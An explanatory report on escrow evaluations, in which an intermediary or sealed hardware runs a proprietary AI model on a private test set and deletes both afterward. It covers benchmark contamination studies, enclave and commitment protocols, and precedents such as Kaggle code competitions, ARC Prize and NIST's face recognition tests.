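# Escrow Evaluation of Proprietary AI Models on Private Test Sets, with Proof of Deletion

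## What does each side need to keep secret, and why does testing put it at risk?

An escrow evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model in which an intermediary holds both the model and the test questions, runs the test, releases only the result that both sides agreed to release, and deletes the rest. The developer, the company that owns the model, usually wants nobody else to have a copy of it. The evaluator, the outside organisation that owns or runs the test, often wants nobody else, including the developer, to see its questions. Sealed computer hardware can replace the intermediary. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that used such hardware.

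Most of these models are large language models, which take in text and produce text. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its inference code is the software that uses those numbers to turn a question into an answer. Anyone who has both can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Many commercial developers therefore keep both on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answer. Other developers publish their weights, so an evaluator can download the model and test it in private.

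A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and grading rules. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) defines the basic score, accuracy over t questions, as (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₜ) / t, where zᵢ is 1 if the model's answer to question i matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. People use this score to estimate how the model would do on similar questions that were not in its training data. Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, makes this estimate unreliable because the model can reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Partial copies and derived versions also count as contamination. For example, a model trained on an English test may score higher on the French translation. The obvious defence is a private test set, whose questions, answers and grading rules stay hidden from the public and from the model's developer.

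### Either way of running the test exposes somebody

Testing through the API is easy, but each call sends the full text of a question to the developer's servers in readable form. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission test. People who take the SAT remember little of the test and pass on even less, while an API operator can log every word. The evaluator can withhold the answer key, but a developer that has the questions can pay someone to answer them.

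Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store the prompts and answers that pass through the service. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that it is unclear whether outside evaluations get this treatment, or whether anyone outside the company could verify it. The designers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, had enough doubt to keep their fully private questions away from OpenAI's o3 model. They tested it on a "semi-private" set instead, and accepted that this set might leak.

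An honest developer can also leak test questions into training by accident. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) notes that these questions reach a company in ordinary user traffic, where they may be wrapped in instructions, cut short or reworded. A filter that looks for known benchmarks will therefore miss many of them. If the test is private, the filter has no known questions to match against.

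The evaluator could ask for the weights and run the test on its own machines, which would protect the questions but expose the model. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, on 2024 figures, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. The inference code is also sensitive, since it can give away design choices that developers now leave out of their technical reports. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark. Many of them work at Google or at OpenMined, which makes the software for the remedy they propose, so they are well placed to know of one but also have an interest in the problem. Some evaluators do get direct access to weights for other work, such as studying a model's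 internal activity, but mostly those with close ties to the developer.

### Why evaluators guard their questions

Good test questions are expensive to produce. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark in which models try to fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had expert engineers review 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewers for each, to select 500. An evaluator who has paid for that kind of work wants to reuse the questions.

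A serious test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may have to contain information that an attacker would want. Bucknall and colleagues give this as a separate reason for secrecy, and here the evaluator fears any leak, even if the questions never reach a training run. These tests are also the hardest for the developer to accept, because finding the upper limit of a dangerous capability requires a version of the model without its safeguards, which is the version the developer least wants to share.

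The third reason is that leaked questions make later scores worthless. The same is true, to some extent, of leaked testing methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars ran software that recognised the official test procedure from steering position, speed and other inputs. The company could write this software because regulators had published the procedure in detail. Similarly, a developer who knows that an evaluator will count only a classifier's true positives can raise that count while letting other errors increase.

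### How much do leaked questions inflate scores?

People often cite a 2024 study by Balloccu and colleagues for more than it found. They collected 255 papers about OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged 212 relevant, and found that 90 had used the ChatGPT website. They did not count API use because OpenAI's policy allowed training on website conversations but ruled out training on API traffic. The datasets in those 90 papers came to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. Where a paper did not report how much of a dataset it had used, they generally assumed all of it. Only about 5.6% of the samples came from material labelled as test or development data, and most of the rest came from datasets that the papers had treated as a whole. The total measures exposure, and the researchers could not see whether OpenAI trained on any of the samples.

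The other study, *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), looked for signs that 31 models had trained on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The researchers measured how much better each model predicted a problem's original wording than a ChatGPT paraphrase. They also gave models the beginning of a problem and checked whether they predicted the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. About half the models seemed to have trained on the benchmarks' training questions. The benchmarks' makers publish these for that purpose, though developers ought to disclose using them. The evidence of training on test questions is much weaker. The small model Qwen-1.8B got every five-token check right on 223 GSM8K training problems and 67 MATH training problems, but on only 25 from the MATH test set. Trask and colleagues cite the study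 as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half the models, which overstates the findings if "leakage" means training on test questions. However, the method can also miss leakage, because comparing a model's results on training and test questions shows nothing if it trained equally on both.

Neither study could measure how contamination affects a score, because no outsider knew what was in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights), and their training text included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of the clean models, which had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the top of the scale. The gain came entirely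 from recall, because when the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores of every contaminated model fell back to those of the clean models, which are almost zero for models this small.

They also fitted a curve to each model's loss on the test set, a measure of how badly it predicts the text:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here C is the computing power spent on training, R is the number of copies, and E(R) is the floor below which no amount of computing power would bring the loss. The floor was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. A single copy brought almost every model's loss below the no-copy floor, so contamination affects a model's predictions well before it improves the score.

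It is hard to say how far this carries over to leading models. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens and the largest of these models trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of its training text. A single benchmark is unlikely to make up that much of a leading model's training text by accident through a web crawl. Further training on fresh text also diluted the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and later stages of training use much less text, so a leaked test would make up a larger share of it.

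Newer work on full-sized models suggests that the problem is real and very uneven. In the same 2026 article, OpenAI described using one model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they had memorized from SWE-bench Verified. All of them reproduced the original human bug fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that, given little more than a task's identifier and a few fragments of its description, each model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it could recall the fix itself or details of the hidden tests.

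*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models that have not had their final training) for leaked test items. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing past its answer. It counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer, word for word, with neither in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. Marking every leaked item wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. The adjusted scores may be too low, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway, or too high, because the method misses paraphrased leaks.

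Developers sometimes correct for this themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that, for the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged problems from its headline numbers. This helps somewhat, but outside readers have to trust the developer's filter.

Almost all of this evidence concerns public tests. None of these studies documents a private test set leaking into a training run through a developer's API. The argument for sealing private tests is that a leak would do damage and the evaluator cannot rule one out.

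### The mutual privacy argument

Bucknall and colleagues stated the two-sided problem most carefully. Each party has a private set P, the things it wants to keep from the other, and a required set R, the things it needs from the other for the evaluation. If P(developer) and R(evaluator) overlap, the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide. If P(evaluator) and R(developer) overlap, the developer needs something the evaluator wants to hide. When both overlaps exist, the parties have a mutual privacy problem.

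Evaluators can use the model's weights, its internal activity, details of how the developer trained it, the training data (to check for contamination, among other things) and proof of which version they are testing. Developers have commercial or legal reasons to withhold all of these. Testing can also expose the evaluator's questions, because the developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling its access securely. The ordinary way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, and whoever watches sees the questions. This conflict is easier to resolve than the first, because the developer has no real need to read the questions itself and a go-between could watch on its behalf.

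From this they argue that outside evaluation cannot be effective without privacy for both sides, and that current practice neglects the evaluator's privacy. This is partly because a developer has more bargaining power where testing is voluntary, since it can refuse terms it dislikes without penalty. They warn that a badly drafted legal duty to submit to testing could shift that power to the evaluator and put the weights at risk.

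Bucknall and colleagues answer two objections to keeping an evaluator's methods secret from developers. The first is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators test them better if they saw the methods. Anthropic made this point after an early audit by the group now called METR, an independent evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues agree, but would rather give the evaluator more access to the model and more information about it, even if the evaluator then spends time rediscovering what the developer already knew. To the second objection, that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluations, they reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators and that secrecy could vary with how sensitive the subject is.

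Calling mutual privacy "necessary" may still be too strong. If an evaluator writes new questions, sends them through the API once and never uses them again, the model cannot have been trained on them before the test, so contamination does not affect the score. Mutual privacy matters most when the questions are too expensive to use only once or too dangerous to show anyone.

### What public tests do better

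Many people read a public test, and they find mistakes in it. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The audit covered only the suspicious cases, so the rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, but it would still be about 16% if every other problem were sound. OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in the meantime.

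*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or retired 480 of the successor's 731 public tasks, in a review that took 23 engineers 404 hours. Many of the repairs changed only the grading files, but in 141 tasks the main fault was that the hidden tests checked for something the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. An OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A separate team began its own repair from problems that people had reported in public, which nobody could have done if the test had been private.

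Grading software benefits in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used open-source testing program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong, and they worked with its developers to fix the problem.

Closed tests have other drawbacks. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that hiding the tasks makes it harder to tell why a score changed, and that developers can still try many versions in private and publish the best result. Truong and colleagues worry about conflicts of interest, since a company that runs a private benchmark may also sell services to the firms it ranks. They would keep the questions, answers and scoring thresholds private, but publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works roughly this way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model, but the model assumes that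 exposing test items lowers a benchmark's validity and that exposing its procedures raises it, so it mostly restates the argument rather than testing it.

The 141 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro had errors in individual questions, so publishing the benchmark's design would not have exposed them. Someone independent has to read the hidden questions to find such errors.

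## How would an escrow evaluation run, step by step?

The idea of an escrow for AI tests came up in December 2023, in a forum exchange under Paul Bricman's post about his paper *Hashmarks* (2023). *Hashmarks* proposes a way to publish a test on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, without revealing the answers. The method comes from password storage. A hash function turns any text into a short string, called a hash, from which nobody can work out the text. Several experts write questions and hash their answers. An auditor, who never sees a readable answer, sends each expert the other experts' questions and collects a second round of hashed answers. The auditor throws out every question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes differ, and publishes the remaining questions in plain text beside the hashed answers. A developer can then put the questions to its model,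 hash the model's answers and look for matches.

Changing one character of an answer changes the whole hash, so each question needs a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. The answer also has to be hard to guess, because anyone can hash guesses until one matches. Bricman slows guessing by using a slow hash function, and he hashes each answer together with its question so that attackers can't reuse their work on other questions. At his settings, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute, so a million guesses would take nearly two years. A model trained on some of the subject matter could shorten the search by trying its likeliest answers first, and Bricman has no further defence against that. A developer can also lie about its score, since it does the grading itself.

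A commenter who was writing this kind of test had a different objection, that the questions themselves reveal too much even without answers. Mixing them with harmless questions would hide some, but he thought others were unsafe to publish among any number of decoys. He proposed an "AI-eval-escrow org" that both sides trust, with a highly secure computing cluster. The evaluator would send the organisation the questions, and the developer would send a copy of the model. The organisation would run the test, report the result, and delete everything in a way it could prove.

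Nathan Helm-Burger almost certainly wrote the proposal. The LessWrong page *All of Paul Bricman's Comments + Replies* names him as the writer of a later reply in the thread, which begins "Yes, I've been imagining" and continues the proposal. Bricman liked the idea and thought that harsh non-disclosure agreements with both sides would be enough in the simplest version, even without technology to prove deletion.

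### A full run

Helm-Burger's outline is only a few sentences long, but later systems fill in most of the steps. Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, built TRUCE, an open-source platform where the owners of models and tests can arrange private evaluations. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol for enclaves, which are sealed, memory-encrypted computing environments designed to stop the machine's operator from reading their contents. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure behind the Google DeepMind pilot, which also used an enclave. Most of these steps would work much the same way if a trusted organisation took the place of the hardware.

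The parties first agree on what to test and what to release. They have to settle which version of the model to use, whether its safeguards are on, how many attempts it gets at each question and who grades the answers. They should also limit the number of runs, because a developer that keeps submitting models to a private test can tune them to it from the scores alone, a problem *CapBencher* aims to solve. TRUCE will not start a run unless both owners consent. The pilot's software lets them decide whether one or both receive the result.

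The less the intermediary releases, the less either side can learn about the other's secrets. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol releases only a single aggregate result. Some evaluators need more, for example those who study the model's internal activity. For them, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit for data that limits how much information about the model anyone could extract.

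Next, each side publishes a commitment to its material, which is a fingerprint that fixes a file without revealing it. The developer can just hash the weights, since nobody could guess them. Test questions are easier to guess, so the evaluator should add a long random string r to the question file x and publish h(r, x), where h is the hash function. If the evaluator later deposits a different file, the fingerprints won't match.

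Commitments also let an independent auditor check hidden questions for mistakes. Rajore and colleagues describe a scheme in which the evaluator commits to each question separately, an auditor picks κ of them at random, and the evaluator has to open those. If at most a fraction α of the questions are sound, the chance that all κ pass is at most about α^κ. With α = 0.95 and κ = 100 this is 0.6%, so an auditor who finds 100 sound questions can be fairly confident that at least 95% of the test is sound. The drawback is that the auditor sees those 100 questions. The auditor and the intermediary must check against the same commitments, because otherwise the evaluator could show the auditor a good test and use a bad one in the run.

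In SWE-bench Pro, the hidden tests went beyond the instructions in 141 of the 731 public tasks. An auditor who checked 20 random tasks, and who could recognise the fault on seeing it, would have had only a little more than a 1% chance of missing the problem entirely. Finding every faulty task would still have required the full review.

The developer then encrypts and deposits the weights and inference code, and the evaluator does the same with the questions, the grading rules and the code that runs the test. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave creates a public key and a private key. Each depositor uses the public key to produce a new secret key, encrypts its files with that secret key, and sends the files with an encrypted copy of the secret key that only the private key can decrypt. Neither depositor ever holds a key to the other's files. TRUCE adds a digital certificate, valid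 for only one evaluation, that the machines use to identify one another. An enclave generates the private key internally and keeps it there, but if people run the escrow, they hold the private key and can read everything.

The intermediary should check that the deposit works before anyone relies on it. In the pilot's procedure, each side can first give the other a mock version of its model or test to write code against. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface. A developer could also supply some harmless prompts with its own servers' answers, so that the intermediary can compare them with the deposited copy's answers.

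This comparison matters because a deposited model can run well and still differ from the one customers use. To fit Meta's Llama-3.1-8B into their enclave, Schnabl and colleagues had to store its weights at lower precision. That version scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 58.9% for the full-precision version on an ordinary graphics processor, which also had room for longer inputs. In their protocol, an enclave compresses the model and publishes a signed record linking the fingerprints of the two versions. The record proves which model the compressed version came from but not that the two behave alike, and the 7.5-point gap suggests they may not.

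When both sides have approved the run, the intermediary cuts the machine off from the network and starts the test. In the pilot's software, the only extra power given to the party that rents the machine is the ability to switch it off. Each side would like to read the other's code first, in case it copies secrets into the output, but that code may contain trade secrets too, so the software lets each side black out passages of its own code. It checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Schnabl and colleagues run the model and the test code in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither can interfere with the software that takes the fingerprints and signs the result. In any version, an error message from a crash might quote a question or reveal how the model is built, so the agreement needs to state who may read error messages.

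The intermediary then releases the agreed result, ideally with a signature over four things together:

sign( h(model), h(test code), h(questions), result )

Schnabl and colleagues put this record in a public log, and TRUCE sends each result to a public leaderboard. Publishing every run makes it harder for a developer to test many versions and announce only the best, at least through the same intermediary. The record identifies the file that the intermediary tested, but the developer could serve its customers a different one. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer therefore also serves the model from an enclave, which compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ.

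Deletion has to cover the model's answers, logs, temporary files, backups and keys as well as the two deposits, because these can also contain or unlock secret material. An enclave destroys its memory-encryption key when it stops, but an organisation has to find and erase each copy. Proving that no copy survives is much harder than erasing the known ones.

Afterwards the developer still has its model, and the evaluator still has questions that the developer has never seen. The intermediary keeps the agreement, the commitments and the signed record. If somebody disputes the score, the intermediary can't re-run the evaluation, because it no longer has the model or the questions. Both sides would have to deposit their files again, and the commitments would show whether the files were the same as before.

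### How this differs from source-code escrow

Software companies have long used escrow for a different purpose. In source-code escrow, a supplier deposits its program's human-readable code with an agent, who gives it to a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The agent may keep the code for years, and the arrangement is useful only because the agent can release it. An escrow evaluation has two depositors, neither of whom ever receives the other's deposit, and the intermediary should hold both deposits as briefly as possible.

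Source-code escrow agents often offer to build the program from the deposit, because the customer might otherwise discover a missing file only after the supplier had gone. An AI escrow needs the same kind of test. But a source-code agent fails mainly by losing the deposit, which the customer can detect by asking to see it, while an evaluation escrow fails by keeping a copy, which neither depositor can easily detect. Experience with ordinary escrow is therefore little evidence of whether an intermediary would delete what it was supposed to.

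### Five ways to place the trust

A trusted organisation is only one of the arrangements that TRUCE supports. The table shows who could read what in each.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted developer: the evaluator uses the API | Evaluator and developer | Developer | That the developer won't train on the questions |
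| Trusted test owner: the evaluator runs the model | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator (everyone, if the weights are public) | That the evaluator runs the test correctly |
| Trusted third party | Evaluator and third party | Developer and third party | That the third party keeps both secrets and runs the test correctly |
| Enclave | Evaluator | Developer | The chip's maker and the software inside the enclave |
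| Secure multi-party computation | Evaluator | Developer | The cryptography and, in the fastest systems, that both sides follow the protocol |

The forum proposal, the third row with a duty to delete, requires a good deal of trust. In *P⁴Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues make a similar complaint that the public has to rely on the organisers of private benchmarks in general to validate the problems, run the test, check the answers and report the scores. They would replace some of this trust with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

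The last two rows look alike in the columns for questions and weights, but they differ in how they treat the model's architecture, the plan of the computation that uses the weights. An enclave can hide the architecture from the evaluator. Secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages and learn only the result, generally requires everyone to know it. Developers may care a lot about this difference. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. They work for Tinfoil, which provides enclaves, so the point favours their product.

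### Can a large model move?

Bricman's main doubt about the escrow was that somebody would have to take a huge model that runs on the developer's own custom systems and get it working on the escrow's machines. He thought leaving the model where it was would be far more attractive.

Moving the model file is a small part of the work. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), which a connection carrying 10 gigabits per second would move in about 27 minutes. A model ten times larger would take about four and a half hours. The developer transfers the model only once per evaluation. When Rajore and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on 5,153 questions on a trusted third party's machine, the model and questions together came to 25.5 gigabytes (GB), and the test required no further transfers.

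Running the model takes more equipment than receiving it. The DeepMind pilot used a single NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 GB of memory. Storing 2 TB of weights would fill 25 of these processors, leaving no memory for processing inputs. Trask and colleagues list clusters of many connected machines as their next step. An escrow can rent or buy the hardware, though, and large models can run in enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a test by the think tank Pour Demain, which ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. Pour Demain used vLLM, an open-source program for running models, so its test doesn't show whether a developer's private software would also run in an enclave.

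That software is the main obstacle. A developer may have written it for particular chips, networks and internal services that the escrow doesn't have. Google avoided much of this problem in the pilot by running its model on its own cloud, but the software still caused trouble. The plan was to rebuild Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from parts of open-source libraries so that the evaluators could check what the code did. Trask and colleagues judged that this would take too much engineering for the project, and kept some proprietary parts that outsiders couldn't fully inspect. AVERI, one of the evaluators, knowingly accepted this. An independent escrow would face the same choice between rebuilding the software and accepting parts that can't be fully inspected. It would also have to get the software running outside the developer's own systems.

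OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also lists practical problems that the organisation has met in its partnerships, such as firewalls that neither side wants to open further and partners who update their software at different times. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing cost. A developer could reduce the work by packaging the model and its software as one sealed program with a standard interface. An escrow that tested the same company's models repeatedly would need to solve most of these problems only once.

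### An inspector in the developer's data centre

In reply to Bricman, Helm-Burger suggested leaving the model where it is. He imagined an international inspector who would arrange for the test to be set up inside the developer's data centre and be responsible for deleting the logs and questions afterwards.

This removes the transfer and most of the software problem, since the model runs on the systems it was built for. It also moves the risk onto the evaluator, because the machines, network and staff now belong to the company that isn't supposed to see the questions. Large computer systems copy data to many places, such as monitoring tools, crash reports and backups, and the developer's engineers know these places far better than a visitor does. An inspector could watch somebody delete a folder without knowing that another system had already copied it. To do the job properly, the inspector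 would need control over a separate group of machines with the developer's usual logging and remote access turned off, and enough technical help to confirm this.

Later proposals use hardware for part of the inspector's job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could assure both sides that each would learn only the final result of an evaluation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which covers checking whether countries comply with AI agreements, combines special-purpose verification hardware in existing data centres with a separate data centre for computations on private material, which the parties have jointly verified. If such a shared centre also ran the evaluations, developers would again have to make their serving software work on someone else's machines.

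## What do hosted competitions and other blind tests show?

Several organisations already run other people's software on data that the software's developers can't see. When Helm-Burger proposed an AI escrow, he cited one example, Google's competition platform Kaggle, where competitors submit a model and receive its score on a private test. He called Kaggle's version "unsecure" but didn't say why.

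### Kaggle can read everything it runs

In a Kaggle competition, a sponsor, usually a company or a research group, provides a problem, some data and the prize money. In the older format, Kaggle gives all entrants the test questions and keeps only the answers secret. Entrants don't have to hand over their models. They run them on their own computers and upload a file of predictions, which Kaggle compares with the answers.

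Kaggle calculates two scores from each submitted file. The score on one part of the test set determines an entrant's place on the public leaderboard, which anyone can see during the competition. The score on the other part determines the final ranking, on the private leaderboard. *Snooping on the leaderboard*, from a Packt handbook for competitors, explains that Kaggle usually splits the test set at random and doesn't reveal which questions belong to which part. Entrants can submit repeatedly and adjust their models to the public score, so the handbook treats a public position as only a rough guide to the final one.

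Entrants could still study the questions, so Kaggle introduced code competitions, in which entrants see only some sample questions. They submit a notebook (a document containing runnable code) and any model the code needs. Kaggle then swaps in the real test set and runs the notebook on its own machines, with a time limit and often without an internet connection, and gives the entrant a score.

A code competition is structured like an escrow evaluation, with Kaggle as the intermediary. "Unsecure" probably refers to how much both sides have to trust Kaggle. Kaggle runs the machines and can read the test set, the code and the model, since nothing in the arrangement hides them. An entrant can't check whether anyone copied the model, and Kaggle offers no proof that it has deleted anything. Notebooks and uploaded models normally stay in the entrant's account after the competition ends.

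The rules on ownership and deletion mostly protect the sponsor. When the trading firm Optiver sponsored a competition to predict how much share prices would fluctuate, entrants could use the data only for the competition. Winners kept ownership of their models but had to grant a non-exclusive licence that let Optiver use them too. Another host, DrivenData, tells entrants to encrypt any competition data they keep on a laptop and to delete all local copies afterwards. An AI developer would want the host to have similar duties to protect the developer's model.

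Hosts also have to decide what to return to entrants besides the score. On DrivenData's forum, an entrant, rasyidstat, asked for the predictions file from a run to find out why it differed from a run at home. Rasyidstat was told that entrants could not download the file but could write useful information to the log, which had a length limit. DrivenData was less strict than usual about logs in that competition because the test data was less sensitive. An escrow would also have to decide, for every test, how much to return given how sensitive the data is.

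Keeping the submitted code lets people find cheating after an entry has been scored, an advantage that an escrow with prompt deletion would lose. In 2019 a team won a Kaggle competition for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, in which entrants predicted how quickly animals would find homes. The team had collected answers for hidden test animals from the site and concealed them in its entry, which used them only some of the time so that the score would look plausible. Another competitor discovered this while helping PetFinder.my put the winning code to use, and Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020.

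TIRA, a platform that universities use for shared tasks (contests in which research groups work on the same problem), cleans up more carefully. In its original design, each group installed its software on a virtual machine. For the test, TIRA cut that machine off from the internet and connected the hidden data. Afterwards it restored the machine to its earlier state, so that the software couldn't keep a copy of the data. The organisers checked the output before the group could see it. But TIRA keeps the software so that researchers can repeat the experiment years later.

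### ARC Prize sorts its questions by where the model runs

Cutting off internet access protects the test set but excludes models available only through an API. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, wants to test those models too, so it divides its tasks into three sets.

Anyone can download ARC Prize's public tasks. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models through their developers' APIs and requires a zero-data-retention agreement from each developer. It calls this set only semi-private because it expects that some tasks may still leak over time. It shares the fully private tasks with a small number of trusted parties and uses them for its Kaggle competition. Under the 2026 rules, competition entries run without internet access, which rules out GPT, Claude and similar models.

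The newest version of ARC-AGI consists of small games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The older ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 fully private puzzles. ARC Prize stores both sets on Kaggle and uses the semi-private one for the standings during the year, much as Kaggle uses its public leaderboard.

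A developer tested through the API keeps its model. ARC Prize calculates the score and publishes it within 30 days of the model's release, or of the test if the model is already public. Competition entrants never see the private questions, but they must hand over their code. Before they learn their official private score, they must also publish their own work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so a company couldn't enter a model it wanted to keep secret.

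As a result, the best-protected questions have mostly been used to test small models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition. The winner scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter model, at about 20 cents per puzzle. Late in 2025, ARC Prize also verified a score of 54%, at about $31 per puzzle, for a system from the company Poetiq that ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside extra software. That system depended on an API, so it couldn't have entered the competition.

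The retention agreements have also caused problems. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined in June 2026 to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The obstacle was Anthropic's policy, described in its *Covered Models*, of keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, because some kinds of misuse only become visible across many requests. This is a reasonable safety measure, but it conflicts with keeping a test secret. The conflict is likely to be worst for dangerous-capability tests, which give the developer the most reason to watch the traffic and the evaluator the most reason to hide the questions.

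Anthropic has since offered eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option for these models, and ARC Prize now lists scores for Fable 5 and its two successors. The option may have let the tests go ahead, though Anthropic says it is for customers' "own internal business applications", which only loosely describes a benchmark.

A retention agreement can also change the system under test. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes Johan Land's entry, a puzzle-solving program built on commercial models. It scored 76.11% when Land ran it on the public puzzles and 72.9% when ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize used OpenAI's zero-retention mode, which turned off tool calling, the feature that lets a model use other programs while it works. OpenAI's API was also unstable at the time, and some drop is normal on unfamiliar puzzles,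 so Land couldn't say how much each cause contributed. The 3.2-point gap is slightly larger than the 3 points ARC Prize's current policy allows for accepting a new ARC-AGI-2 score from an outside entrant.

### Would ARC Prize notice a leak?

ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train freely on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores shrinks, the semi-private tasks may be leaking too. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set was harder to begin with, and ARC Prize has given conflicting answers for ARC-AGI-3. In its April 2026 paper, it described the public games as "materially easier" than the private ones. In its current policy, it describes them as harder than the semi-private games and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. A higher score on the semi-private games would therefore be suspicious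 if the paper is right, but normal if the policy is right.

The best models' scores also leave little room for a gap. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the top score was 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. A leak at one company couldn't explain all three scores, and there is no particular reason to suspect one. Running the same models on the 55 fully private games would be the obvious check, but ARC Prize can't do that through an API without exposing those games too. An escrow evaluation could avoid that exposure, and this check seems to be one of its clearest uses.

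Hiding the questions doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. In its reasoning on an ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think used green for the value 3 and magenta for the value 6. ARC-AGI uses the same colour code, but ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material, but can't tell whether Google included it deliberately. The public puzzles alone could explain this, so it isn't evidence that any hidden puzzle leaked. In response, ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

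### NIST tests companies' secret software

The closest precedent to an escrow for commercial models is a US government programme in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on photographs that the developers never see. NIST long called it the Face Recognition Vendor Test, and has since split it into one programme for recognising faces and another for analysing them. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the submission procedures stayed the same.

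NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* sets out the steps for one of these tests, which is free to enter. A developer signs an agreement and adapts its software to NIST's published interface. The developer then runs the software through a validation package to catch faults before submission, encrypts the result, and sends NIST a link to it. The developer submits the software as a compiled library, which is machine code that a computer can run but a person can't easily read.

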